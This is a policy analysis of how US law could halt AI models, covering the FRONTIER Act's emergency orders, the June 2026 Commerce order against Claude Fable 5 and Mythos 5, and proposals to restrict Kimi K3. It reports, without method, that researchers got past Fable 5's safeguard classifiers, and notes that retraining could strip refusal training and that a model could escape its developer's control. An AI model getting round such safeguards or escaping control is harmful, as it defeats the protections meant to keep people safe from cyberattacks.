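### How a FRONTIER order would apply to published weights

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026) contains a detailed procedure for halting a model. Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced it in the U.S. House in July with Lori Trahan, a Democrat. Trahan announced an updated version on November 19, according to Targeted News Service. Hashim and colleagues report that the revision sets no binding federal safety standards and that Obernolte is not formally a sponsor. The revision keeps the power to block models, but it may have changed the procedure in the July text.

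Under that text, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a developer's development, release or internal use of a model after finding an imminent catastrophic risk. "Imminent" means present or impending. There must be a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve help with a weapon that is not publicly available, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model escaping its developer's or user's control.

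The bill's definition of weapons assistance includes the words "not publicly available". After a release, a publisher might argue that its model's help no longer meets this definition because anyone can download the model. The Secretary could answer that another clause, on information that is public elsewhere, counts only sources "other than a foundation model", so Congress evidently did not want one AI model's availability to excuse another. That answer is persuasive, but the bill would be safer if the definition used the same wording.

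The bill covers publishing weights because "deploy" includes making a model available for others to copy and modify. It also lists releasing an existing model's weights as an example of a "substantial modification". The developer would then have to publish a report on the model's capabilities and risks by the time of release, but would not need permission.

The bill covers only models trained with more than 10^26 operations, which leaves out many open-weight models. According to OpenAI's documentation, training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million chip-hours on Nvidia H100s. At about 10^15 operations a second, roughly the chip's maximum at a precision commonly used for training, this comes to 7.6 × 10^24 operations, less than a tenth of the threshold. The new regulator could raise the threshold by regulation but could not lower it, even though developers keep finding ways to get the same capability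 from less computation. The bill would therefore not cover a small model with a dangerous speciality, the kind Newsom mentioned in his veto.

If a company had already published a model above the threshold and the Secretary wanted it stopped, an emergency order would bind the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone who knows of the order and "acts in concert or participation" with them in the restricted activity. This wording resembles the federal courts' rule on injunctions, which stops people from helping a bound party evade an order but does not generally bind people who act independently. If OpenAI were the developer, it would have to take down its download page. A hub that kept the official page open in cooperation with OpenAI would probably be bound too, but a hospital that had downloaded the file months earlier and had no further dealings with OpenAI probably would not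 be.

Unless the Secretary decides otherwise, the order applies to every version of the model that someone makes by fine-tuning, compressing, trimming or merging the original. It also applies to models developed after the order that learn in substantial part from the original's outputs. If an unconnected start-up made one of these models, the order covers the model but does not clearly bind the start-up. The Secretary might try to bind the start-up by naming it as a "frontier developer" in its own right. The definition of a frontier model gives some support to that reading because it counts the original training run together with later fine-tuning, but the same reading would make anyone who fine-tuned a very large model at home a frontier developer.

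The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office describes two stages of orders. The Secretary can issue a provisional order, lasting at most 45 days, on a preliminary determination. Unless the danger is too urgent, the developer must first get a chance to respond and fix the problem. A final order requires a full written finding and lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only by making a new finding. The developer can seek a hearing, where the government has to justify the order, and can later challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington. Each violation could cost up to $10 million a day, and a person who wilfully violates an order could go to prison for up to ten years, a penalty that the EU's powers over models don't include.

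Expiry dates suit a closed model, which the developer can repair while the service is off. If the weights have been published, the developer could use the expiry date to argue for reopening its download page. The Secretary must lift an order if the restricted activity would no longer present an imminent catastrophic risk, and the developer could argue that restoring the page would add no danger because copies are already widely available. The government would have to show that an easy official download would still let people get the model who otherwise would not. That might be true of casual users for months, but the argument would weaken as mirrors spread.

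This procedure would give companies that built on the model little protection. Only the developer may ask for a hearing or apply to have the order lifted. The Secretary could exempt particular users or purposes, for example by letting hospitals keep using the model with specified safeguards. Every order must include a timetable for compliance. The emergency section does not require the Secretary to consult or compensate downstream developers.

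The bill would also limit the government by making its emergency section the only means by which any federal official, including the president, could restrict a developer's model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. To address such a risk, the administration could no longer rely on informal pressure or a statute written for another purpose. Limits of this kind are disputed in the lobbying over federal legislation. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argued that a leaked draft Anthropic had circulated would arguably make it harder to prevent a dangerous release than it is under existing law.

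### Approval before release or a halt afterwards

Licensing had seemed out of favour before Schiff's bill. OpenAI once advocated licences for powerful models, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, but policymakers later moved towards published safety frameworks. The case for requiring approval before release is stronger for open weights than for closed models, because that is when the government can still keep the file from spreading.

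A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. Let *p* be the chance that a model is dangerous, *q* the chance that tests before release would reveal it, *H* the harm that would follow, and *r* the share of that harm that a later halt could still prevent. Compared with relying on a later halt, approval before release prevents an expected additional harm of

*p* × *q* × (1 − *r*) × *H*.

Suppose a model has a 1% chance of being dangerous, tests catch half of dangerous models, and a dangerous model would do $1 billion in harm. Requiring approval before release is then worth an extra $500,000 for a closed model if a halt would prevent 90% of the harm, and $4 million for an open-weight model if a halt would prevent only 20%. These figures are invented, but the eightfold difference depends only on how well a halt works. A delay that costs the public $2 million would be worthwhile for the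 open-weight model but not for the closed one.

Opponents can dispute the other terms. The tests may catch few dangers, especially when testers have to judge every version that someone could make from the weights. If testers demand proof that no modification could be harmful, they will approve almost nothing. A refusal also prevents less harm if an equally capable model is available elsewhere, which was NTIA's reason for measuring marginal risk. An American licence would restrict American publishers most, while a developer in China could post its weights on a hub outside American jurisdiction. The United States might then produce fewer open models without reducing the number of dangerous ones available there.

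Approval also burdens small developers more than large ones. A large company can pay for months of testing and earn money from its existing products while it waits, but a university group or small laboratory may be unable to do either. A developer that publishes its model also has less reason to bear the expense than one that sells a closed model, because the benefits go largely to people who pay it nothing. In December 2026 the Business Software Alliance, a trade group for software companies, urged lawmakers to preserve access to open weights, citing benefits that include lower AI costs across many industries (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*). Secret approval criteria would make the problem worse, because a publisher could not know before training a model whether it would be allowed to release it.

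A halt after release avoids most of these problems. Harmless models go out without delay, and the government intervenes only when it has evidence about a particular one. But by the time a regulator halts an open-weight model, the halt tends to have lost much of its effect. It also shifts the expense to people who had no part in the decision to publish. If a regulator halts a model a year after release, the companies that obey may have to rebuild their products, while someone with a hidden copy carries on. Refusing the release would have avoided that rebuilding, because nobody had yet built a product on the weights. Downstream developers may therefore gain more from checks before release than their trade groups' opposition to restrictions suggests, provided the checks are quick and the decision is reliable.

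Staged release would combine some advantages of both. The developer would first offer the model only on its own servers, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.6, and publish the weights after a fixed period if no serious danger appeared. A halt during that period would be fully effective. However, the testers would need fuller access than UK AISI and CAISI had to Kimi K3 before its release, because they would have to retrain the model as an attacker would.

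Approval before release cannot replace the power to halt a model, since some dangers will become apparent only after the weights are public. The draft SAFE AI Act contains both, but approval would start later. According to Hashim and colleagues, the Commerce Secretary would get emergency powers almost immediately, while most other measures would wait 18 months. Developers could publish several generations of open-weight models in that time, and the government could respond only by halting them.

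## The order that took Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline in June 2026

On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop giving foreign nationals access to its two newest AI models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic switched both models off for all customers that night, and most users could not regain access until July 1. People were already using the models, but because both are closed, Anthropic could carry out the whole order by itself. The case therefore offers a baseline for judging halts of open-weight models.

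### From launch to shutdown

Anthropic launched the models on June 9. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to a few trusted partners, who use it to defend computer systems. Fable 5 was for the general public, so Anthropic added classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests and answers that look like help with hacking. Anthropic made them strict enough to block many harmless requests, to reduce the chance that a dangerous one would get through. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had helped test Fable 5 and had approved its release (*US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, Reuters report in the Miami Herald, 2026).

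Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, then found a way past some of the safeguards, and the government learned of their report. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said officials asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model and turned to export controls only when the company refused.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time on a Friday. It required a licence for any "export, re-export, or transfer" of either model to any foreign person, wherever that person was, and threatened criminal and civil penalties (News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026)). The licence requirement covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had about 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's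 *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026).

Anthropic cut off Americans too, although the letter did not require it, because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time and continuing to serve everyone would have broken the order. Anthropic's other models stayed online.

Anthropic staff met officials almost daily over the next two weeks. On June 26 a second letter dropped the licence requirement for supplying Mythos 5 to organisations named in an annex, as Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported. The exemption also covered foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic, but Fable 5 remained blocked.

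Lutnick lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own services the next day. Access through the Amazon, Google and Microsoft cloud platforms was to follow as quickly as possible. In exchange, Anthropic had promised to look for and fix security risks, work with the government on standards for releasing models, and report malicious activity. The June 30 letter reserves the government's right to impose the controls again if circumstances change or Anthropic breaks its promises. Spencer Fane points out that the letter sets no criteria for doing so and guarantees no notice, hearing or appeal.

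### How serious the danger was

The government feared that someone who got past Fable 5's safeguards could use the model to find and exploit weaknesses in software. Sacks said the bypass gave access to the "operability of a cyber weapon". Lutnick's letter did not describe the bypass and instead cited the risk that the models would reach military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern.

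Anthropic called the finding minor. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described the vulnerabilities the company had seen as few, simple and already known. Anthropic later tested weaker models and found that many could identify the same vulnerabilities. In the one case where Fable 5 had also shown how to exploit a vulnerability, every model Anthropic tried could do the same, including Kimi K2.7, an earlier model from Kimi K3's developer. If Anthropic's tests are right, switching off Fable 5 left the reported capability available in other models.

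The tests came from a company with a product to defend. But more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts supported the company in an open letter, and Anthropic says that CAISI, the government's testing centre, judged both the old and the new safeguards extremely strong. The government released no technical evidence in reply. Still, matching the examples in one report does not prove that the same bypass couldn't unlock anything worse. An official who knew how capable the unprotected model was might have wanted it offline until someone had checked whether it could.

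Earlier in 2026, Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the government had put the company on a national security blacklist. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* (2026) reported speculation that officials were singling Anthropic out. Rozenshtein adds that the government reportedly had no plans to control other models with comparable hacking abilities. The public evidence doesn't show how much this history influenced the order.

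### Whether using a model is an export

Lutnick's order was an "is informed" letter. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) uses these letters to tell a particular company, in confidence, that it now needs a licence for something it exports. The requirement takes effect without public consultation. BIS had used them fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China.

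The letter cited two legal grounds, described in Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the department impose interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations, the detailed rules under that act, lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries.

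Both grounds are open to challenge. Section 744.22 concerns a short list of countries, but the letter applied to foreign persons from every country, and Mayer Brown found no precedent for using the section that broadly. Four members of the House asked in a letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), whether the department had consulted other agencies and given public notice, as section 4817 requires. One of them, Jay Obernolte, introduced the FRONTIER Act the following month.

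A more basic objection is that people who use a hosted model may not receive an export at all. The regulations cover sending an item out of the country and "deemed exports", in which someone releases technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that a Fable 5 user receives neither kind of export, because the user only gets answers to questions and never sees the model's weights, architecture or source code. BIS explained in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology.

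BIS had also published three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014 that companies rely on to treat remote use of software as outside export controls. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act to extend export controls to remote use, which suggests that House members thought BIS lacked the power to regulate it.

BIS could answer that it had never ruled on a company serving its own model, as Anthropic was. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* describes the 2009 and 2011 opinions as dealing with companies that rent out computing power and with technology belonging to their customers.

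The government could also point to distillation, in which someone with access to a model can transfer some of its abilities to another model by training that model on the first one's answers to a huge number of questions. The Harvard Law Review essay replies that the regulations exclude the machine-readable form of a program from deemed exports, even though a skilled person can work back from it to the source code. If the possibility of recovering source code does not turn access into a release, the possibility of distillation probably does not either.

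Rozenshtein thinks a better argument is that the model's answers could count as controlled technology. The regulations define technology as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, and instructions for a cyberattack might qualify. This could justify blocking dangerous answers, but a ban on all foreign use also blocks harmless work such as drafting contracts and debugging websites. To defend the ban, the department would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards could not reliably separate dangerous answers from harmless ones, which depends on the disputed evidence about the bypass.

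Rozenshtein thinks the export rules fit model weights better than access to a model, because the weights are the technology itself. A control on Fable 5's weights would have affected only Anthropic's foreign staff, since the weights never left the company's servers. Open-weight developers do distribute their weights, but the regulations exclude technology that is already public. The department therefore had the clearest practical power over hosted access, although its legal authority there was most doubtful.

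### What customers lost

Anthropic said it had deployed the model to hundreds of millions of people. They had no warning, and the government did not consult the businesses among them before imposing or lifting the controls. Customers could switch to another Anthropic model, such as the less capable Opus 4.8, without finding a new supplier. It is not publicly known how many did so or how much work they lost.

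Some users could not substitute an older model. The UK AI Security Institute was evaluating the new models when the order cut off its access, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). The order was meant to reduce a security risk, but it interrupted an allied government's work on measuring that risk.

On June 23, Legion LegalTech of San Jose, California, asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the government's directive, and said it would seek an injunction while the case continued. The company sells drafting and case-management tools to lawyers and builds them on Anthropic's models. Some of its programmers are Canadians who work from Canada, so it would have been affected even if Anthropic had been able to block only foreign nationals.

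In its complaint, Legion called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential", arguing that a company cannot regain the competitive position it loses during a suspension. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026) quotes Legion's claim to a contractual right to use Fable 5, which it said was "integral to building and operating its platform". That is a strong claim about a model that had been on the market for three days, and Anthropic's older models were still available. Legion may well have lost valuable development time, but no judge tested its account of the damage.

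Legion dropped the suit after Anthropic restored access, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). Spencer Fane represented Legion, and Shutzer, one of the firm's lawyers, said that every company building on American AI still faced the same threat. The court never decided whether access to a hosted model is an export. The controls lasted 18 days, and Legion took 11 of them to file its complaint, so a short halt like this can easily end before a court rules on it.

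Customers also had trouble finding a remedy in their contracts. The law firm Spencer Fane writes that the 18-day outage was longer than the brief ones for which suppliers usually give credits, but shorter than those that might let a customer end the agreement. The firm sells advice on such contracts, but its point is easy to check against an ordinary service agreement. Another law firm, Greenberg Traurig, advised developers and their customers in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) to consider whether they need controls based on users' nationality. With such controls, Anthropic might have kept serving most Americans, although Legion's Canadian programmers would still have lost access.

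While Fable 5 was offline, Anthropic trained a new classifier for it that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocks harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. When the classifier blocks a request, Opus 4.8 answers instead. Some customers therefore got back a slightly less useful product and could not keep using the old version.

### Whether customers moved to open weights

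Suppliers of other models saw an opportunity. The Chinese developer Z.AI released the open-weight GLM-5.2 on June 13 and promoted it as a model that any business in any country could run on its own hardware. Rio de Janeiro's city government published an open model a day later, and the Japanese company Sakana advertised "frontier capability without the risk of export controls". In *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) present all three announcements as responses to the order. That may be true of the advertising, but leading models can't be trained in a few days, so these must have been well advanced before June 12. Graylin and Rosenwasser also say that users around the world lost trust in American AI, but they don't measure that loss.

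Some figures do show more use of open-weight models in June. Vercel's *AI Gateway Production Index* (2026) covers a service that passes requests from companies' applications to many models. Open-weight models processed 29% of the service's tokens (the small pieces of text in which suppliers measure usage) in June, up from 11% in April. Vercel does not attribute the rise to the order. The rise may have begun in the six weeks between the end of April and the order, and the controls were in force for only about 18 days of June.

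Price probably had a lot to do with it, judging by the same figures. Open-weight models accounted for 29% of tokens but less than 4% of spending, so they cost at most about a tenth as much per token as closed models. Companies were probably using them for large volumes of cheap work. A customer who had paid for Fable 5 because it was the most capable model available had more reason to switch to another leading closed model than to an open-weight one.

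Chinese open-weight models had also been gaining users long before the order. On OpenRouter, a similar service, they went from less than 2% of traffic in late 2024 to about 61% of usage among the top models in 2026, according to Graylin and Rosenwasser. The shutdown may have sped up this shift, and it gave open-weight suppliers a good sales argument. Showing that it caused customers to switch would require comparing daily figures for companies that had been using Fable 5 with those for similar companies that had not.

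### The same letter with the weights public

Anthropic kept Fable 5's weights on its own servers, so there were no downloads for the order to stop. If it had posted the weights on Hugging Face on June 9, people would have had more than three days to download them before the letter arrived. Anthropic could then have deleted its official page, which would have stopped many later downloads.

Anthropic's decision to comply in June ended the service everywhere, including on its partners' cloud platforms. Had the weights been public, other hosting providers could have been selling access to the model by June 12. An "is informed" letter binds the company that receives it, so the Commerce Department would have had to identify each American provider and write to it separately. It would have had little power over a provider in Singapore or Brazil that downloaded the weights before the order.

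The largest difference is that existing copies of an open-weight model would have kept working. When Anthropic turned off its servers, customers kept the answers they had already received but not a working model. If Legion had been running Fable 5 on its own machines, its Canadian programmers could have gone on using it at least until the government contacted Legion too. A foreign military-intelligence agency with its own copy would have ignored any letter and could have gone on using the model. The order would have failed to stop the users Lutnick named, while Anthropic's paying customers lost their service.

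Derivative models were hardly an issue in June, because customers never held weights they could modify or merge. At most, someone might have trained another model on the models' answers collected in the first three days, and the licence requirement covered only Fable 5 and Mythos 5. If the weights had been public, people could have uploaded modified versions within days.

The partial reopening on June 26 also relied on central control, because Anthropic could restore Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations and keep everyone else out. Anthropic could also fix Fable 5 for all users at once by putting a new classifier in front of it. Anyone running their own copy could have left that classifier out.

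For the same reason, the dispute that led to the order would have been different. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model, and much of the difference between them is software on Anthropic's servers. Fable 5 also had some training to refuse dangerous requests, but others could probably have undone it cheaply by retraining the model. Publishing Fable 5's weights would therefore have been close to publishing Mythos 5. Officials would have had to judge what the model could do without any safeguards, instead of arguing about whether one bypass was minor.

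A settlement like the one on June 30 would also have been hard to reach for an open-weight model. Anthropic could promise to detect security risks and report malicious activity because every request passes through systems it controls, and it had required customers to let it keep their Fable 5 data for 30 days so it could investigate misuse. If the weights had been public, Anthropic could have made those promises only for its own service, and the government would have had much less to gain from negotiating with it.

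## Kimi K3 and the American debate over restricting it

Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 as a hosted service on July 16, 2026 and published the weights on July 27. The Chinese model cost far less to use than comparable American ones and came close to them on several public rankings, which alarmed parts of the Trump administration. Officials discussed at least half a dozen ways to keep Chinese open-weight models out of American products. As of early December 2026, they are not known to have adopted any measure that stops people in the United States from downloading, hosting or running K3.

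Six weeks before Moonshot released Kimi K3's weights on July 27, the Commerce Department stopped Claude Fable 5 with a single letter to its developer. The department could not compel Moonshot to stop K3, or recall the weights once they were public.

### The eleven days before publication

From July 16 to July 27, K3 was in effect a closed model, and Moonshot could still have postponed releasing the weights. A halt during that period would have prevented every public download.

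Apart from Moonshot itself, only the Chinese government could have made that decision. It "certainly has the ability" to stop Chinese companies from releasing weights, by legal or other means, according to Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*

The American government could have tried to keep Kimi K3's weights off the American company Hugging Face by declaring a national emergency and forbidding Americans to deal with Moonshot. That would have slowed downloads in the United States, but Moonshot could have posted the weights on a Chinese hub such as ModelScope, and anyone who downloaded them there could have uploaded them elsewhere. The American government could also have asked the Chinese government or Moonshot to delay the release, though no such request is publicly known. The European Commission could have done even less, because its powers over models began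 on August 2, six days after Moonshot released the weights.

American officials spent much of this time accusing Moonshot of theft. Michael Kratsios, the president's chief technology adviser, said the company had copied Fable 5 through distillation, which meant training K3 on the American model's answers. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and others made similar claims. Moonshot denied it. According to Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* (2026), the AI researcher Nathan Lambert thought it unlikely that Moonshot had used Fable 5, because the public had been able to use that model for only about 18 days in total before K3 appeared. Moonshot might still have copied older models, but *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) reports that Dean Ball of OpenAI also doubted that distillation could explain K3's performance, even though his company had every reason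 to complain.

An accusation of copying is a poor basis for a halt order aimed at catastrophic risk, because it would cover harmless models that were copied and miss dangerous ones that were built honestly. Just Security suggests that an American company with such a complaint should go to the International Trade Commission, which can bar infringing imports. That option appears unavailable for weights, because a federal appeals court held in 2015 that the commission's power covers material things, not electronically transmitted data.

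### What the joint assessment found

The British and American testing institutes published their assessment of K3 on July 23, while Moonshot still had sole control of the weights. One of their two main tests, ExploitBench, gives a model 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome and measures how far it gets in turning each one into a working attack. K3 scored 32%, against 24% for Z.AI's GLM-5.2, which in June was the strongest open-weight model at cyberattacks. K3 never achieved the most serious result on the test, which is running any code the attacker chooses on the target, while the most capable models achieved it on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks.

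The other test was a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 step 11, and the leading American models step 28.5. K3 completed the whole attack in one attempt out of ten. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own if someone directed it to and gave it initial access. However, the simulated network had no defenders, and its designers had deliberately left a way through it.

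The institutes called their results preliminary and did not report a catastrophic risk. They tested only cyber capabilities, so they neither found nor ruled out a danger from biological weapons or loss of control. They based their estimate of K3's overall cyber ability on ExploitBench alone.

The comparison with American models may also understate how much K3 added to the risk. The institutes tested the American models with safeguards off to measure their full abilities, but the public gets them with safeguards on. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks during the tests, so an ordinary criminal may find it more useful than a stronger model that refuses to help. To assess marginal risk, as NTIA recommended in 2024, an official would have to compare K3 with what such a person could already use, including GLM-5.2.

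The margin of safety was also likely to shrink. Uren cites UK AISI's estimate that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed models at cyberattacks. If that lag held, an open-weight model would match the leading American models of July 2026 at cyberattacks between November 2026 and February 2027.

### The Entity List and sanctions

The Entity List names foreign organisations that nobody may supply with American goods, software or technology without a licence. According to Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI*, the Commerce Department considered adding several Chinese AI laboratories in 2025. Officials who wanted to avoid stifling innovation blocked the plan, but it was revived because of K3. A listing restricts what people send to a company, and a person who downloads the company's weights sends it nothing that needs a licence.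 The law itself would therefore fall well short of cutting off American access to the laboratories' models, which Axios reports would be the practical effect of a listing.

Commerce put Z.AI, also known as Zhipu, on the list in January 2025. Yet in July 2026 Hugging Face used Z.AI's GLM-5.2 to investigate the attack on its own systems, and the coding tools Cursor and Windsurf have integrated Z.AI models, according to Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, an essay by a former State Department official. A listing makes it harder for a laboratory to buy chips and may deter American partners, but hubs, hosting providers and people with copies remain legally free to distribute, host and use its models.

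Treasury sanctions would reach further. Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), the president can declare a national emergency and forbid Americans to pay, contract with or provide services to a foreign company. Bessent said that both sanctions and Entity List designations would be "on the table" for companies that steal American technology through distillation, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China*. If Treasury sanctioned Moonshot, Hugging Face would probably have to close the company's account.

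K3's licence would make sanctions unusually effective against hosting providers. Any business that sells access to models and has more than $20 million in annual revenue must reach a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially. Sanctions would make that agreement illegal, so a large American provider could not offer K3 without breaking either the law or the licence. The same sanctions would do much less to stop providers from hosting GLM-5.2, because its permissive MIT licence requires no agreement with Z.AI.

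The sanctions would probably face a legal challenge. IEEPA does not let the president regulate the import or export of "information or informational materials", and in 2020 two federal courts relied on that exception when they blocked restrictions on TikTok. American users of K3 could argue that its weights are information because they are a file of numbers. The government could reply that people use weights as a tool rather than read them. Neither argument is obviously right. Either way, a company that already has K3 and never deals with Moonshot could probably keep using its copy, because the sanctions would apply to dealings with Moonshot.

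### Rules for American hosts and users

Supply-chain rules would come closer to a halt order than any other measure officials considered. The Commerce Department can prohibit transactions in technology from companies under the control or jurisdiction of a foreign adversary through its Information and Communications Technology and Services (ICTS) programme. A rule of this kind could bar American companies from hosting Chinese models or sending requests to servers in China. Commerce circulated draft rules against Chinese open-source models within the administration in the summer of 2025, but these also came to nothing.

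Just Security describes two precedents. In June 2024 Commerce banned the products of Kaspersky, a Russian antivirus company, because Russian law could force it to help the intelligence services. New sales had to stop within a month and updates about two months later, but people who already had the software could lawfully keep using it. Antivirus software soon loses its value without updates, so the ban on supply gradually ended its use. K3 needs no updates, so existing users' copies would work as well as before under an identical order.

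In January 2025 the Commerce Department banned a whole category of technology for internet-connected cars if the supplier was under Chinese or Russian jurisdiction. A similar rule for AI could cover every Chinese model above a certain capability, and derivatives too if Commerce defined the category broadly. It would bind American hubs, hosting providers and cloud companies. The executive order behind such rules extends to "use", so officials could even order a hospital to stop running its own copy if they knew it had one. Hosts in other countries could still serve non-American customers.

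The ICTS programme rests on IEEPA, so opponents could again invoke the exception for information. It also applies according to who controls the supplier, so Commerce could not use it against an American model such as gpt-oss-120b, even if the model turned out to be very dangerous.

In 2025 the White House also considered an executive order that would have let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for any breach. Because a provider can secure its servers but cannot guarantee how a model will behave for every customer, a careful one would probably stop offering Chinese models. Providers now promise very little. Microsoft states in its documentation that it has not evaluated the models it does not sell directly, including Chinese open-weight ones, and it leaves safety testing to customers. Liability would give providers a reason to test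 the models themselves. The order would not affect self-hosting, however, and an executive order alone probably could not give injured people a right to sue.

Members of Congress have concentrated on what the government itself buys. The China FIREWALL Act, a House bill that Josh Gottheimer and Nick LaLota introduced on October 1, would stop federal agencies from using or buying AI models from "foreign entities of concern". Agencies would have to remove such models already in use and could no longer buy software built on them. Section 1651 of the Senate's defence bill would direct the Defense Department to prohibit models from ten Chinese developers, including Moonshot, and their derivatives, including models made by fine-tuning, compression, merging or distillation. Both were still proposals in mid-October, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking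 Action* (Zhou, 2026). In November the Republican chairs of two House committees also recommended keeping Chinese models out of federal contract work (*US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, The Record, 2026).

A purchasing ban can influence companies that have no government contracts, since a software firm that hopes for one may avoid K3 in all its products. Enforcing the ban would depend on suppliers knowing what their products contain. The government has had trouble with this in its own software. Reuters reported in September that a federal website for searching proposed regulations was running on a model from the Chinese company Alibaba.

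The mildest option would require companies to disclose which Chinese models they use. Treasury and the White House science office discussed making businesses post this on their websites, according to *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026), a Reuters story from November. Officials hoped embarrassment would discourage use without a ban that might anger industry or Beijing. Airbnb, for example, runs its customer-service agent on Alibaba's Qwen. The company said most of its AI activity relies on American models, and that it runs the few Chinese ones only through approved US-based providers.

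Disclosure alone would not stop anyone from using Chinese models, but the notices could make a later halt order easier to enforce by identifying many of the businesses that run them. They would not identify criminals or hobbyists. The notices might also mean little to the public. The former State Department official argues in Just Security that labels are meaningless unless the government also publishes thorough evaluations of the models.

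### Why export controls leave published weights alone

Kratsios and Bessent described K3 as a problem of American technology leaving the country. Their critics thought this did not match the main proposals, which would have restricted a foreign product coming in. Just Security calls this "the puzzling idea of imposing export controls on imports". Even for models made in the United States, export law can do little once the weights are public.

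The Export Administration Regulations generally exclude published software and technology, with a few exceptions, including one for some encryption software. Section 734.7 counts software and technology as published when the public can get them without restrictions on passing them on, for instance from an open website. The exclusion lets scientists and programmers share their work openly without a government licence. It also reflects how licensing works, since refusing a customer a licence is only effective if the customer can't get the item another way. Tech Policy Press, an online magazine, gives a practical reason for leaving open weights uncontrolled: nobody can contain their distribution after publication.

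In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS, the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, issued the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule set up a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips and created the first export control written for model weights, classified as 4E091. BIS applied the control to "certain advanced closed-weight" models, and WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI* (2025) gives the threshold as 10^26 training operations, including any later fine-tuning. Weights that met the definition of "published" were exempt regardless of the model's capabilities.

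Oddly, the exemption meant that a developer might need a licence to send its weights to one company abroad but could post them for the whole world without one. BIS had some reason to accept this in early 2025, because the most capable models were closed. The rule also exempted closed models less powerful than the best open one. The exemption would have failed if a leading developer had published a dangerous model, because publication would have ended the export controls on it.

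WilmerHale adds that whether a model counts as published depends on its licence. K3 would probably qualify, because its clause on large hosting businesses restricts one kind of commercial use and anyone may still download the weights. A model whose weights were available only to approved users probably would not qualify, and export controls could apply to it.

The rule had little practical effect because BIS announced in May 2025, under President Trump, that it would not enforce it. On November 19, 2026, BIS formally removed most of the rule, including the classification for weights, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced* (2026). The United States therefore again has no export control written specifically for model weights, open or closed, and the June order against Anthropic relied on more general powers.

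### Arguments over a ban

On July 27, the day K3's weights came out, technology companies published a letter urging the government not to impose broad restrictions on open models. Just Security reports 179 initial signatories and says OpenAI, Google, SpaceX and Amazon joined later. Lawfare, a legal publication, lists Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 others, so the number probably grew. The signatories asked the government to let American developers keep using open models "already available worldwide, with proportionate safeguards". They argued that a ban would handicap American companies while competitors abroad kept using the same cheap and adaptable models.

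Many of the signatories had money at stake. Nvidia sells the chips that run open-weight models, and cloud companies rent out servers for them. The other side had commercial interests too. A source told Axios that leading AI laboratories or their allies proposed a ban on open-source models to the administration every three to five months. Anthropic did not sign the letter. It said it opposed a blanket ban but wanted action against distillation by Chinese companies and safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed.

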